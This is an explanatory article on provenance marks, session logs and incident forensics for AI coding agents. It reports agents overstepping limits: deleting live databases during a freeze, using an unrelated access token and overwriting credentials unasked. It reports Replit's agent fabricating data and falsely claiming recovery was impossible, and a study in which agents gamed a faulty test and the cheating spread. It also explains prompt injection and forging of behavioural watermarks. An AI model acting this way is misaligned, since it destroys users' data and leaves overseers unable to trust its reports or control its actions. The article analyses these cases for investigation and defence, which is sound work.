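Zeng and colleagues also tried to compare TrajMark with AgentMark, but the coding frameworks reported only the chosen action, not a list of probabilities. So they adapted AgentMark to choose at random among equivalent read commands at every opportunity, and task success fell to 18.4%. This result suggests that swapping read commands too often can hurt a coding agent, but it is weak evidence about AgentMark as published.

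The verifier still recovered the number from at least 96% of batches after 20% of the logged actions were randomly changed. The number was less secure against someone who knew where the marks were, since removing 30% of the marks left it readable in only 10 of 27 batches.

TrajMark's alarms are imprecise. When one action was changed, the alarm typically pointed to a region of 15 actions, in runs that averaged about 41. The seals also protect less than a hash chain does, because they cover each edit's type and file name but not its content. Somebody could change the logged timeout from 3 to 20 without setting off an alarm.

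### Which agent wrote which passage?

Sometimes no log survives, for example when an engineer pastes a report by several agents into an email and leaves out their names. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which gives each agent its own key for a token-level watermark. An auditor with all the keys moves a window along the text, scores the text inside it for each agent and looks for the points where the highest-scoring agent changes.

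In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. An ordinary green-list watermark with a separate key for each agent got 79% to 83% right, so using separate keys accounts for much of the benefit. Two language models guessing from the text alone got at most 32% right.

Nian and colleagues then gave a model transcripts of failed tasks and asked which agent had caused the failure. Depending on how they phrased the question, the model was right 35% to 54% of the time when the transcripts included the agents' names, and at most 4% of the time when they didn't. When the watermark was used to recover the missing names, the model was right 22% to 24% of the time, which is a large improvement but still means that most of its answers were wrong.

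The watermark had no significant effect on two sets of mathematics problems. All these tests used conversations or short answers, not code. A message like "tests pass, ready to merge" would be much too short for this method, which also requires every agent to cooperate. Nian and colleagues did not test whether someone could forge an agent's mark.

### Forged behaviour and fresh session numbers

Behavioural watermarks are at risk of forgery because agents face similar situations repeatedly. If the key makes the same action more likely each time, someone who sees enough logs may learn the pattern without learning the key. They could then make another agent's log look as if it came from the key owner's agent.

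*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on household tasks. The simulated forger studied 200 marked logs, then altered 50 unmarked ones. The verifier either checked for an owner named in advance or had to pick the owner from 256 possible identifiers.

| What determines the favoured actions, besides the key | Forgeries that passed for the named owner | Forgeries attributed to the owner from 256 |
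|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, as in AgentMark | 17 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Preceding actions, as in the similar SeqWM | 9 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| General meaning of recent observations | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| The same, plus a new session identifier | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The fix is to include a new identifier for each session in the calculation, so that patterns from old sessions don't carry over. The identifier can be public, but a trustworthy party has to issue it and prevent its reuse. When the forger had studied logs from the same sessions, 44 of 50 forgeries passed and the verifier attributed 25 to the owner.

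The session-bound mark correctly attributed 42 of 50 genuine household runs, but only 13 of 30 runs on a simulated shopping site. When runs were combined in groups of five, it identified the right owner every time. Deleting the session identifier from a log made attribution impossible. The method changes the probabilities of actions, and Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that it leaves task success unaffected.

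TrajMark relies on file names, which also recur between runs, but Rahaman and colleagues didn't test whether its marks could be forged. Ji and colleagues studied a different defence, which uses a secret key to sort actions into groups. It cut the success rate of forgeries made from new actions from 100% to 21%, and to 1.2% at a stronger setting. But forgeries that chained together steps from genuine logs still passed 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

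### When a watermark is worth having

Zeng and colleagues themselves prefer cryptographic logs when a trusted logger can add hashes or signatures and later users preserve and check them. Most companies can arrange this for agents in their own pipelines, because they control the software that runs the agents. Such a log can record a full session number and the exact text of an edit without changing what the agent does. The company has to keep the log long enough, because a watermark can't recover it once it's deleted.

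A customer who uses an agent through a reseller may have no one they can trust to log its actions. Gao and colleagues describe a reseller that presents a developer's agent as its own, or advertises an expensive agent and runs a cheaper one. The reseller stores the logs for billing and can edit them before the customer sees them. The developer could sign each log, but the reseller could remove the signature.

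TRACE puts two marks in the log for this case. One is in the agent's choice of action and depends on the previous action, so deleting part of the log disturbs it only locally. The other is in whether one or two records follow each action, so rewording the records doesn't affect it. If the reseller damages one mark, a verifier can still find the other.

In tests on ToolBench and ALFWorld, the marked agent succeeded about as often as the unmarked one. Deleting 70% of the observation records lowered the z-score for the action mark from 11.3 to 4.1, which is still strong evidence. When a language model replaced logged actions with plausible alternatives, the action mark's score eventually fell below zero, while the score for the record counts stayed at 14.3. Heavy deletion and rewriting together defeated both marks.

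A single run often contains too little evidence to detect a mark. ToolBench tasks offered only about 1.4 usable choices each, so Gao and colleagues had to combine many tasks. Coding agents may have the same problem at steps where only one action makes sense, such as running the tests after an edit.

TRACE also assumes that the verifier has some information the reseller can't change, including which actions were available at each step. A developer that keeps its own record of every run could compare the disputed log with that record. The watermark is more useful if the developer has deleted the record, or if the reseller has changed the log so much that nobody can tell which run it came from. In either case, the customer needs help from someone who holds the developer's keys.

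### Marks for the model that reads the text

An agent receives issues, web pages, tool results and other agents' messages as text, alongside its instructions. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Rahaman and colleagues cite a study of 45 live MCP servers in which malicious tool descriptions led agents to misuse genuine tools in up to 72.8% of test cases.

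Developers can mark untrusted text before the model reads it. They might put it between two boundary strings, or insert an unusual character between the words, and tell the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. The boundary strings should be random and new each time, because an attacker who can predict the closing string can write it and put instructions after it.

These marks are labels, and the model may ignore them. Ordinary software can reject a message with an invalid signature, but the coding agent might repeat a malicious instruction from an issue in a correctly signed message to the orchestrator. The software that runs the orchestrator should therefore limit what the orchestrator can do after reading such a message, for example by requiring a person to approve any deployment.

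## Do marks help to reconstruct an incident?

Marks help an investigator mainly by leading to a session log. A trailer or a signed record can connect a faulty line to the session that wrote it, and the investigator can answer most of the remaining questions from that session's log. A watermark adds little inside a company's own repository, where people usually already know that agents write much of the code. It becomes more useful once text has left the repository or the logs are gone.

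### What the investigator has to find out

In the timeout example, the service fails at night and its log fills with "No reply from database after 3 s". The engineer on call has to find out what changed and when, which process changed it, what instruction it was following, who gave permission, and what else it changed. The last question can be the most urgent, because the agent may have made the same edit in another service that hasn't failed yet.

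Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, study similar questions in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. They first establish what the agent could do, what information it had, what people told it and what it did, and then ask what caused each action. An action may follow a direct instruction, the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous one, or no instruction at all, and sometimes nobody can tell which. The timeout edit came from an ambiguous instruction, since the issue was about pages hanging and the agent chose three seconds.

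### The timeout, one record at a time

The engineer can start investigating without any mark. Git's blame command finds the commit that changed `timeout` from 30 to 3 that afternoon, and reverting it ends the outage. If the agent worked through Ana Silva's account, the commit shows her name.

The edit is far too short for a watermark detector to help with. The detector might find a mark in the pull request description, which would show that a particular company's model probably wrote it. But Ana could have changed the number by hand and asked a model to describe the change.

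The `Assisted-by: LLM` trailer, if accurate, shows that AI took part. The `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer is far more useful because it links to the session.

The attestation records `coding-agent-17`, the model version, session `run-20931`, Ana as the person who assigned the task and Ben Okoro as the approver. A search for the session number would find any other commits with attestations from that session. The attestation doesn't contain Ana's instructions or the agent's reason for choosing three seconds.

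If the session log still exists, the engineer can read the issue, the agent's commands and the test results, and see that the agent never checked how long real queries take. The log also shows that the agent shortened the timeout in a reporting service, so the engineer can repair that service before it fails.

| Question | Git history alone | Watermark | Trailer | Attestation | Session log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
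| What changed? | Yes | No | No | Confirms the exact version | Yes, including abandoned attempts |
| When? | Yes, though the committer can set the date | No | No | Time of signing, if recorded | Time of each step |
| Which process? | Only an account | At most a model, from the description | A tool, or a link to the session | Agent, model and session | The session |
| On what instruction? | No | No | Only through the link | Only who gave it | The full text |
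| With whose permission? | At most the account that merged it | No | A sign-off, if genuine | The approving account | Only if the session recorded the decision |
| What else did it touch? | Other commits from that account | No | Other commits with the same link | Other commits with the same session number | Files and commands, committed or not |

None of these records shows whether Ben read the change before approving it, and only the monitoring data shows the heavy job that slowed the database.

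### What a session log leaves out

Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's session transcripts were the richest evidence it left. They contain messages, tool calls, results and some of the model's reasoning. But OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text it gave the model at each step, and its memory files may have changed since. Providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries of the reasoning, and the reasoning itself often leaves out what influenced an answer.

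Repeating the task doesn't fill these gaps, because an agent may handle the same request differently each time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file. If the engineer reran the timeout issue and the agent chose ten seconds, that would not cast doubt on the log.

A log may also contain too little detail. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an attack in which GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research reports, read a poisoned document and produced a false report. The log helped an analyst trace the fault to the agent's document collection, but it didn't record which function call had loaded the document. The program contained 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside content, and clues from the log reduced these only to 1,518. Checking them by hand would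 have taken hours.

Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups the code by the kind of information it handles. An analyst using Origin found the right call in all eight test incidents. However, Origin is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. Most coding agents choose their next step as they go, so this result may not apply to them. The timeout edit is also an easier case, because the log includes the name of the file the agent changed.

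Long logs are hard to read. Agent ATO, a tool by Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026), turns a coding agent's console log into a timeline that can highlight file edits or test runs. Kawamoto and colleagues have not yet tested whether it saves developers effort. Giving the log to a language model isn't a reliable alternative. When Nian and colleagues gave a model transcripts of failed tasks with all the agents' names intact, it identified the step that caused the failure in only 12.5% to 25.5% of cases.

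### How much a detected watermark adds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents write 90% of a company's commits and all of them use models with a watermark that the company can detect. The detector finds the mark in 60% of the agents' commits and wrongly reports it in 1% of the human ones. Out of 10,000 commits, the results would be:

| | By agents | By people | Share by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
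| Mark found | 5,400 | 10 | 99.8% |
| No mark found | 3,600 | 990 | 78% |

Before the test, the odds are 9 to 1 that an agent wrote a given commit. The test detects a mark on 60% of agents' commits and 1% of people's, so a detected mark multiplies the odds by 60, to 540 to 1. It finds no mark on 40% of agents' commits and 99% of people's, so the absence of a mark multiplies the odds by about 0.4, to about 3.6 to 1, which still favours an agent.

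Neither result would change the investigation much, because the engineer had good reason to suspect an agent before the test and would still have it afterwards. A detection rate of 60% is also far too high for a one-line edit. If the detector flagged 1% of such edits, whether an agent or a person made them, the probability that an agent made this one would stay at 90% after either result.

Suppose the company runs ten agents on the same model, with the same watermark key, and each writes 9% of the commits. A detected mark raises the probability that a given agent made the edit from 9% to just under 10%. The engineer still can't tell which of the ten made it, but a session number would identify the agent.

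### Agents that deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit when it deleted his live database during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin's main published evidence was his conversation with the agent, in which it wrote that it had acted without permission. He said that the agent had also fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that backups existed and that users could restore a project with one click, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

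Nobody disputed that the agent had deleted the data, so a mark showing AI involvement would have added nothing on that point. A record of origin could have helped separate fabricated data from real data. Names and email addresses are too short for a watermark, but if the agent had used its own database account, a log of that account could have listed every row it added.

Restoring the project could also have destroyed evidence. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which warns that a rollback discards the "AI conversation context" along with later changes. An investigator should therefore save the conversation before any rollback.

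*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes another deletion in detail. On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the systems it manages, but Grigorev had left his on an old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied over an archive that contained the old state file.

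The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of Grigorev's course platform. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted those systems, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev reconstructed the events from the agent's output, the state file and records in Amazon's cloud console. Amazon's support staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and its visible backups, but they found another copy and restored it after 24 hours.

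Grigorev had been watching the agent, so he didn't need a mark to identify it. He had missed the swap of the state files, which a record of the file each command used would have shown. Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That is partly right, but the missing state file led only to the duplicates, and the deletion happened after the file was back.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a problem with login credentials while working in a test environment. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, in nine seconds.

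Crane published the command, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, gives the same one. Crane, who had created the token to manage web addresses, says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that narrower tokens existed, but accepts that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

The command was too short for a watermark, and it couldn't carry a trailer because it wasn't part of a commit. Railway's system treated the request like one from a person's command line or an automated build. A log that identified only the token would have linked the deletion to managing web addresses, which was unrelated. A token issued only to the agent would have identified the agent in Railway's records, and giving that token narrower permissions could also have prevented the deletion.

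Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with a list of the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weaker evidence than the command, because the model wrote it afterwards and could have produced a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. Replit's agent was wrong when it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Crane's own account reports that the deletion also destroyed the backups, but Railway later restored all the data, and Abdelwahab explains that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable.

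A smaller incident at Railway is closer to the timeout case. In murphycrews's *Incident Report*, Railway's own agent wrongly concluded that a service had no storage. It created some, overwrote the user's credentials and started a deployment without asking. It then asked the user for the original credentials. In the timeout case, Git keeps the old value of 30, but here the user needed the old credentials themselves. A signed hash of them could have confirmed that a value was correct, but nobody could have recovered the credentials from it.

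### What to save, and what an auditor can check

An investigator should first copy whatever will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The model's working memory may be overwritten within a single request, and the full prompt usually disappears with the request unless somebody logs it. Logs and agents' action records last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest. A company that uses another company's model can usually get the logs but not the weights or training data.

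An investigator who restarts OpenClaw to see what went wrong could easily lose evidence, because the program deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it starts. Session transcripts are safer, because OpenClaw renames them instead of erasing them when somebody deletes a session.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times, session identifiers and version numbers. For tools, they also recommend keeping errors and the state before and after use. Their list doesn't include watermarks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that companies should save the agent's reasoning and a full copy of any memory it can rewrite.

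Such logs can contain personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving investigators more on request. Companies would keep full logs for a set period, or longer if an investigation needed them. Under some customer agreements, the provider normally stores nothing, so it may have no log to supply.

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the records. Investigators usually hash each piece of evidence when they collect it, store it where nobody can change it and record everyone who handles it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose adding a verifiable, time-stamped link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model version, settings and documents behind it. Without that link, an auditor might test a model that the provider has updated since the incident. The model name in the timeout attestation provides only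 part of that link.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend that investigators state their confidence in each finding. For the timeout, an investigator could say with high confidence that session `run-20931` made the edit, if the platform had signed the record and kept the log, but could explain only tentatively why the model chose three seconds. Nobody has yet tested their proposed procedure on a set of real investigations, and they note that the field still lacks agreed standards of evidence.

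### When a watermark may be the best evidence left

Code often leaves its repository. A contractor may deliver a folder of files without their history, or somebody may post a company's code on a public website. The trailers and session links stay in the repository, and an attestation helps only if somebody has kept it and the file hasn't changed. A watermark is copied along with the text, so Claude's could show that Claude had probably processed a long file, but not which customer had used Claude. A company that had added its own identifier to the file might be able to show that the code came from its agents, unless somebody had since rewritten it with another model.

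Logs can also disappear or be altered. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing OpenClaw's runtime log with the session transcript, since a tool call that appears only in the log may be a sign of tampering. If only one record survives, a watermark can provide a separate check. For example, the surviving log might show that a colleague wrote a 300-line module by hand. A strong watermark in the module would be a reason to doubt the log, although someone could have forged the mark. The watermark could not restore missing instructions or approvals. A hash-chained log with its latest hash stored elsewhere is better protection, provided the company sets it up before the incident.

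A watermark may be most informative when a company suspects someone of using an unregistered tool, because such a tool leaves no session log on the company's systems. Suppose 2% of developers secretly use an agent for all their long files, and none of the approved tools shares its watermark. With the same illustrative detector as before, a positive result on one long file raises the probability that its developer uses the agent from 2% to about 55%. If a second long file by the same developer also tests positive, the probability rises to about 99%, as long as the detector's errors on the two files are independent.

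That would justify asking the developer about the tool, but it wouldn't prove that the agent wrote the code, since the agent might only have edited it. Most software companies currently couldn't run this check for Claude anyway, because they have no access to the detector.

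## Do marks help people to oversee agents?

Marks can help people supervise agents, mainly when the marks identify a particular agent or session. Teams can use a plain "AI" label to send a change to stricter review, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the label makes reviewers more careful. The label is also becoming a poor way to sort changes, because AI already writes most of the code at some companies.

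### Sending agents' changes to stricter review

A supervisor has to act before anybody knows which change will cause trouble. One option is to require a second reviewer or extra tests for every change an agent wrote. A label is enough to apply this rule if the agent's software or the code-hosting platform adds it automatically, because the rule depends only on whether an agent wrote the change. A watermark would work less well because a detector would miss edits as short as `timeout: 3`.

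Reviewers have to see the label while they review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) supports this with a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code unaided.

Many developers say they are already stricter with agents than with people. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they required more evidence for the AI-written ones. While they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Unclear ownership would make 29% pause over an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one, so marking who is responsible for a change may matter as much as marking it as AI-written.

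Surveys like this may overstate the difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which also asked reviewers about both kinds of pull request, warns that asking for a direct comparison may have affected the answers. Review seems less strict in practice, since most of the agent-written pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had no recorded review.

### How reviewers react to the label

Several experiments have tested whether people judge code differently when told that AI was involved. Rahman and colleagues summarise two, by Tang and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, by Gai and colleagues, and reports its own experiment at Microsoft. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on fixes for security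 flaws.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 28 students | More checking of some kinds, and better performance |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | No clear effect on which revisions they accepted |
| Gai and colleagues | Engineers at a large Chinese technology company | Rated authors 9% less competent, but reviewers who used AI themselves showed almost no such bias |
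| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | No detectable effect on ratings or number of comments |
| Iannone and colleagues | 111 students and 14 professionals | Some switched to the patch described as human-made; most ignored the label |

Butler and colleagues gave each engineer four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The commit message indicated whether the author had used AI, and the page showed the author's rank. Engineers gave the same code lower ratings when a junior colleague appeared to have written it, but the AI label made no detectable difference. Almost all of the engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves.

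This is good evidence that admitting AI use did authors little harm at Microsoft. It also suggests that a label may not make reviewers look harder, because the engineers did not leave more comments on the code labelled as AI-assisted. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant noticed the label, so some may have missed it.

A label can also change a decision without improving it. Iannone and colleagues asked participants to choose between two patches, then told them falsely that a person had written one of them. AI had written both, so anyone who switched because of the label did so based on false information.

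A company that wants stricter review should therefore enforce it in software, for example by blocking a merge until two people have approved it. It could also give more attention to complex code, since developers in the experiment by Singh and colleagues accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, whatever its label.

### Comparing agents by their defects

A team that wants to know which of its agents causes the most faults needs the agent's name, and preferably the model version, on every change. The label "AI" is too broad for this. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged pull requests by five agents and by people for 90 days. On several measures, quality and later maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people. The Linux kernel's shortened tag, `Assisted-by: LLM`, would have hidden those differences.

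According to the overview in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular repositories. They also accepted Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same authors wrote themselves. Common reasons for rejection were abandonment by reviewers, duplication of other work, and failed builds or tests. Larger changes fared worse for every agent.

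Nearly all this research depends on marks to find the agents' work. Many of the studies use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 agent pull requests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) says these were identified by bot accounts, platform labels and commit metadata. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which tracks defects from AI-written commits in over 6,000 repositories, also relies on explicit Git metadata and acknowledges that it misses some AI-assisted changes.

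Unlabelled agent changes can distort a comparison between agents and people because researchers count them as human. Suppose agents and people each make 1,000 changes, and 10% of the agents' changes and 5% of the people's are faulty. If 65% of the agents' changes have no label, as at the startup in Manji's study, a researcher would add 650 agent changes to the human group. The apparent human fault rate would rise to 7%, and the gap would shrink from five points to three.

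The labelled changes may also be unrepresentative. AIDev's Claude Code pull requests all come from developers who left the trailer in place, and their code may be better or worse than that of developers who removed it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that searching commits and searching pull requests identified almost entirely different groups of agents. The pull requests tended to add new features and the commits tended to be maintenance, so an agent's apparent speciality depended on which kind of search researchers used.

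The bias may be growing. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) argues that undetected agent work is much more common in newer projects. A company can avoid most of this problem in its own repositories if the software that runs its agents records every session. The company would still have to compare similar tasks, since an agent that gets the hardest issues will probably cause more faults.

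### Finding agents nobody registered

An unregistered agent may leave a default label or its provider's watermark, but a supervisor can't count on either. Signed records help only indirectly, by letting a company refuse any change that doesn't come from a registered agent or an employee. The company would still accept changes from an unregistered agent working through an employee's account.

Writing style can also help to identify agents. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* suggests that maintainers use it to enforce their rules on AI. Ghaleb also tested whether a classifier could recognise an agent it had not seen in training as unfamiliar. According to the blog post *AgenTag and Open-World Agent Attribution*, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84, and ten labelled pull requests were enough to add a new agent to the known ones.

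However, agents' styles change with new models. According to the blog post, the average F1 across the known agents fell from 0.805 to 0.749 when the test pull requests came from a later period. A company would therefore have to keep retraining the classifier.

### How cheating spread between agents

Supervisors may also need to know which other agents have picked up an error or a bad habit. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents (counting each agent once per round it played).

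Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the wrong test, for example by returning the answer that the test expected. In team experiments, agents could open a shared file of teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted or rejected each piece.

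When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the wrong test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one of the two problems, only the planted agents cheated.

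Vaid did not test provenance marks. The labels in the shared file showed whether the system had accepted the code, not which model had written it. But the results show why a team might want to trace influence. After finding one cheat, the team would also have to find the agents that had seen it.

### Tracing the influence

A watermark or a hash would probably not find those agents, because every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code, so there was no copied text to match. To list the agents that had seen the cheat, and then the agents that had seen those agents' work, the team would need a session identifier on each entry in the shared file and a log of which sessions had opened the file. The same search could find agents that had read the mistaken three-second timeout and used it in other services.

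Links between pull requests are too rare to replace such a log. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found references between agents' pull requests in only 4.2% of cases, and people created most of the references.

A list of exposed agents would help the team decide what to do next. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Restarting the exposed sessions might therefore remove much of the effect. Warnings also helped in the networks, where they kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

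Exposure doesn't prove influence, though. In the networks without warnings, 11% of the agents that were not planted, or about 21 of 191 per network, cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. At most six of them could have seen it. The others must have cheated for a different reason, possibly because they saw honest teammates fail the test. Tracing the planted cheat would have missed most of these early cases.

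### When nearly all code is partly AI-written

If almost every change carries an AI label, the label can't help a supervisor decide where to look. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that humans remain involved as AI automates parts of its research.

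At Google, an "AI" label would therefore apply to most changes, while a label for changes that no person had steered would apply to about 12%. A team with time to examine one change in ten would find the second label far more useful. But "steered" could mean anything from a single prompt to an hour of corrections, so the team would have to define the term and automatically record which changes meet the definition.

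Some companies check everything instead. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, and an automated Claude reviewer checks every change before it can merge, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That gain is worthwhile and requires no labels, but other checks would still need to find the remaining two thirds or so.

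### Concealment and safety

People have a reason to hide AI use if a label brings suspicion or delay. Butler and colleagues describe thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, covering work from analytics to creative writing, in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. The Microsoft result suggests that this stigma can fade where everyone uses AI. Stricter review delays the author's work, so it is a penalty even without stigma.

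Clear rules may increase disclosure. Rahman and colleagues cite research that links disclosure policies to more disclosure, although projects that adopt such policies may differ in other ways. Automatic labels are more dependable where a company controls its agents. Where it doesn't, it can base the extra checks on what a change does, so that the author gains nothing by deleting a label.

A mark of origin doesn't show whether a change is safe. The same session could write a good timeout and a bad one, and both would carry the same mark. If one agent's changes cause faults 4% of the time and another's 2%, it makes sense to review the first agent's changes first, but 96% of them will be fine. A rule that every change to a live service's timeout must pass a test with a slow database would catch a timeout that was too short, whoever wrote it.

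### Proposals for agent identifiers

Researchers who want more visibility into agents generally ask for more than a label on text. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It describes identifiers as a generalisation of watermarks, because they also cover an agent's use of tools and outside services. They would therefore cover actions such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

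*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual agents even when they run on the same model, and logs of the messages and tasks that agents pass to one another. A team would need both the identifiers and the logs to trace a cheat through one of Vaid's networks. The framework also recommends deciding in advance who is accountable for what, since investigators may never find a single agent or person who caused a failure.

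There is little evidence yet on how well these proposals work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, which is harder to arrange with human workers. But it warns that agents work too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Software would therefore have to read most of the logs and pick out the few sessions that a person should examine.

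## What can a mark reveal to outsiders?

If a watermark has no payload, someone with a detector can learn that a particular company's model probably helped to write a text, but not who used the model. Labels and signed records can reveal much more, such as employees' names, the model version and links to prompts. Some signing systems publish part of this information in a log that anyone can read.

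### Watermarks and user numbers

According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark and its key contain no information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. But anyone who stole the key could scan public repositories for Claude's work, including files published long before the theft. This might expose a contractor who had promised hand-written code.

A payload needs very few bits to carry a customer or session number. Ten bits distinguish 1,024 developers, and 24 bits distinguish about 16.8 million customers. *MCGMark* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is designed to trace malicious code to the person who asked a model for it. It puts a 24-bit user number into at most 400 tokens of code, which worked in about 85% of cases. It avoids comments and variable names, which are easy to change. MCGMark marks everything the model writes, because harmless code can later become part of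 malicious software. Every customer's code would therefore carry that customer's number.

Prose needs less room. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) recovered payloads of 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from 200 tokens of text, about the length of a short pull request description. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested payloads of up to 64 bits. With 32 bits for each, a payload of that size could hold a timestamp to the second and a user ID that distinguishes four billion users.

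*QuantileMark* (2026) defends user numbers by arguing that only the provider can link them to a person, and that a mark does no harm while the text stays private. But companies publish code, sell it and send it to contractors. Anyone who obtained the key could also group files by user number without knowing whose numbers they were, and one file with a known author would then identify the rest of its group. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting the payload. Encryption doesn't prevent this grouping if a user always gets the same encrypted value, so a new random number for each session is safer.

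### Hidden characters

Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, can also mark text. Two different ones can stand for 0 and 1, so a string of 24 could add a customer number even to a one-line edit. Anyone who knows the encoding can read the number without a key. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark adds no hidden characters.

Hidden characters are unsafe in code because programs process them even though people can't see them. If a zero-width space follows the word `timeout` in a YAML file, the setting has a different name. The service may ignore it and use a default value, while a reviewer sees a normal line. Python refuses to run a program with a zero-width space in a variable name. If the character is inside a quoted password or web address, the program starts but the login or request fails.

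Other invisible characters change the order in which text appears on screen. Attackers can use them to show a reviewer different code from what the compiler reads. Some editors highlight invisible characters for this reason. A team that used invisible characters as marks would find it harder to spot an attack.

### Labels and session records

Anyone who can read a commit can read its trailers. The trailers on the timeout commit contain Ana Silva's name and email address and a link to the session log. An outsider who can open the link may also find a customer's data, plans for an unreleased product or a password that somebody pasted into a prompt.

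A record in Cursor's Agent Trace format can link to the session and the prompt, and Cursor's example includes a workspace identifier. Even if the links are private, a file path like `src/launch/brazil_payments.py` could reveal a planned product to a competitor, and the model version could help an attacker choose a prompt injection that works on that model. The specification doesn't define where to store the records or who may read them, so they could end up in a private database or a public repository.

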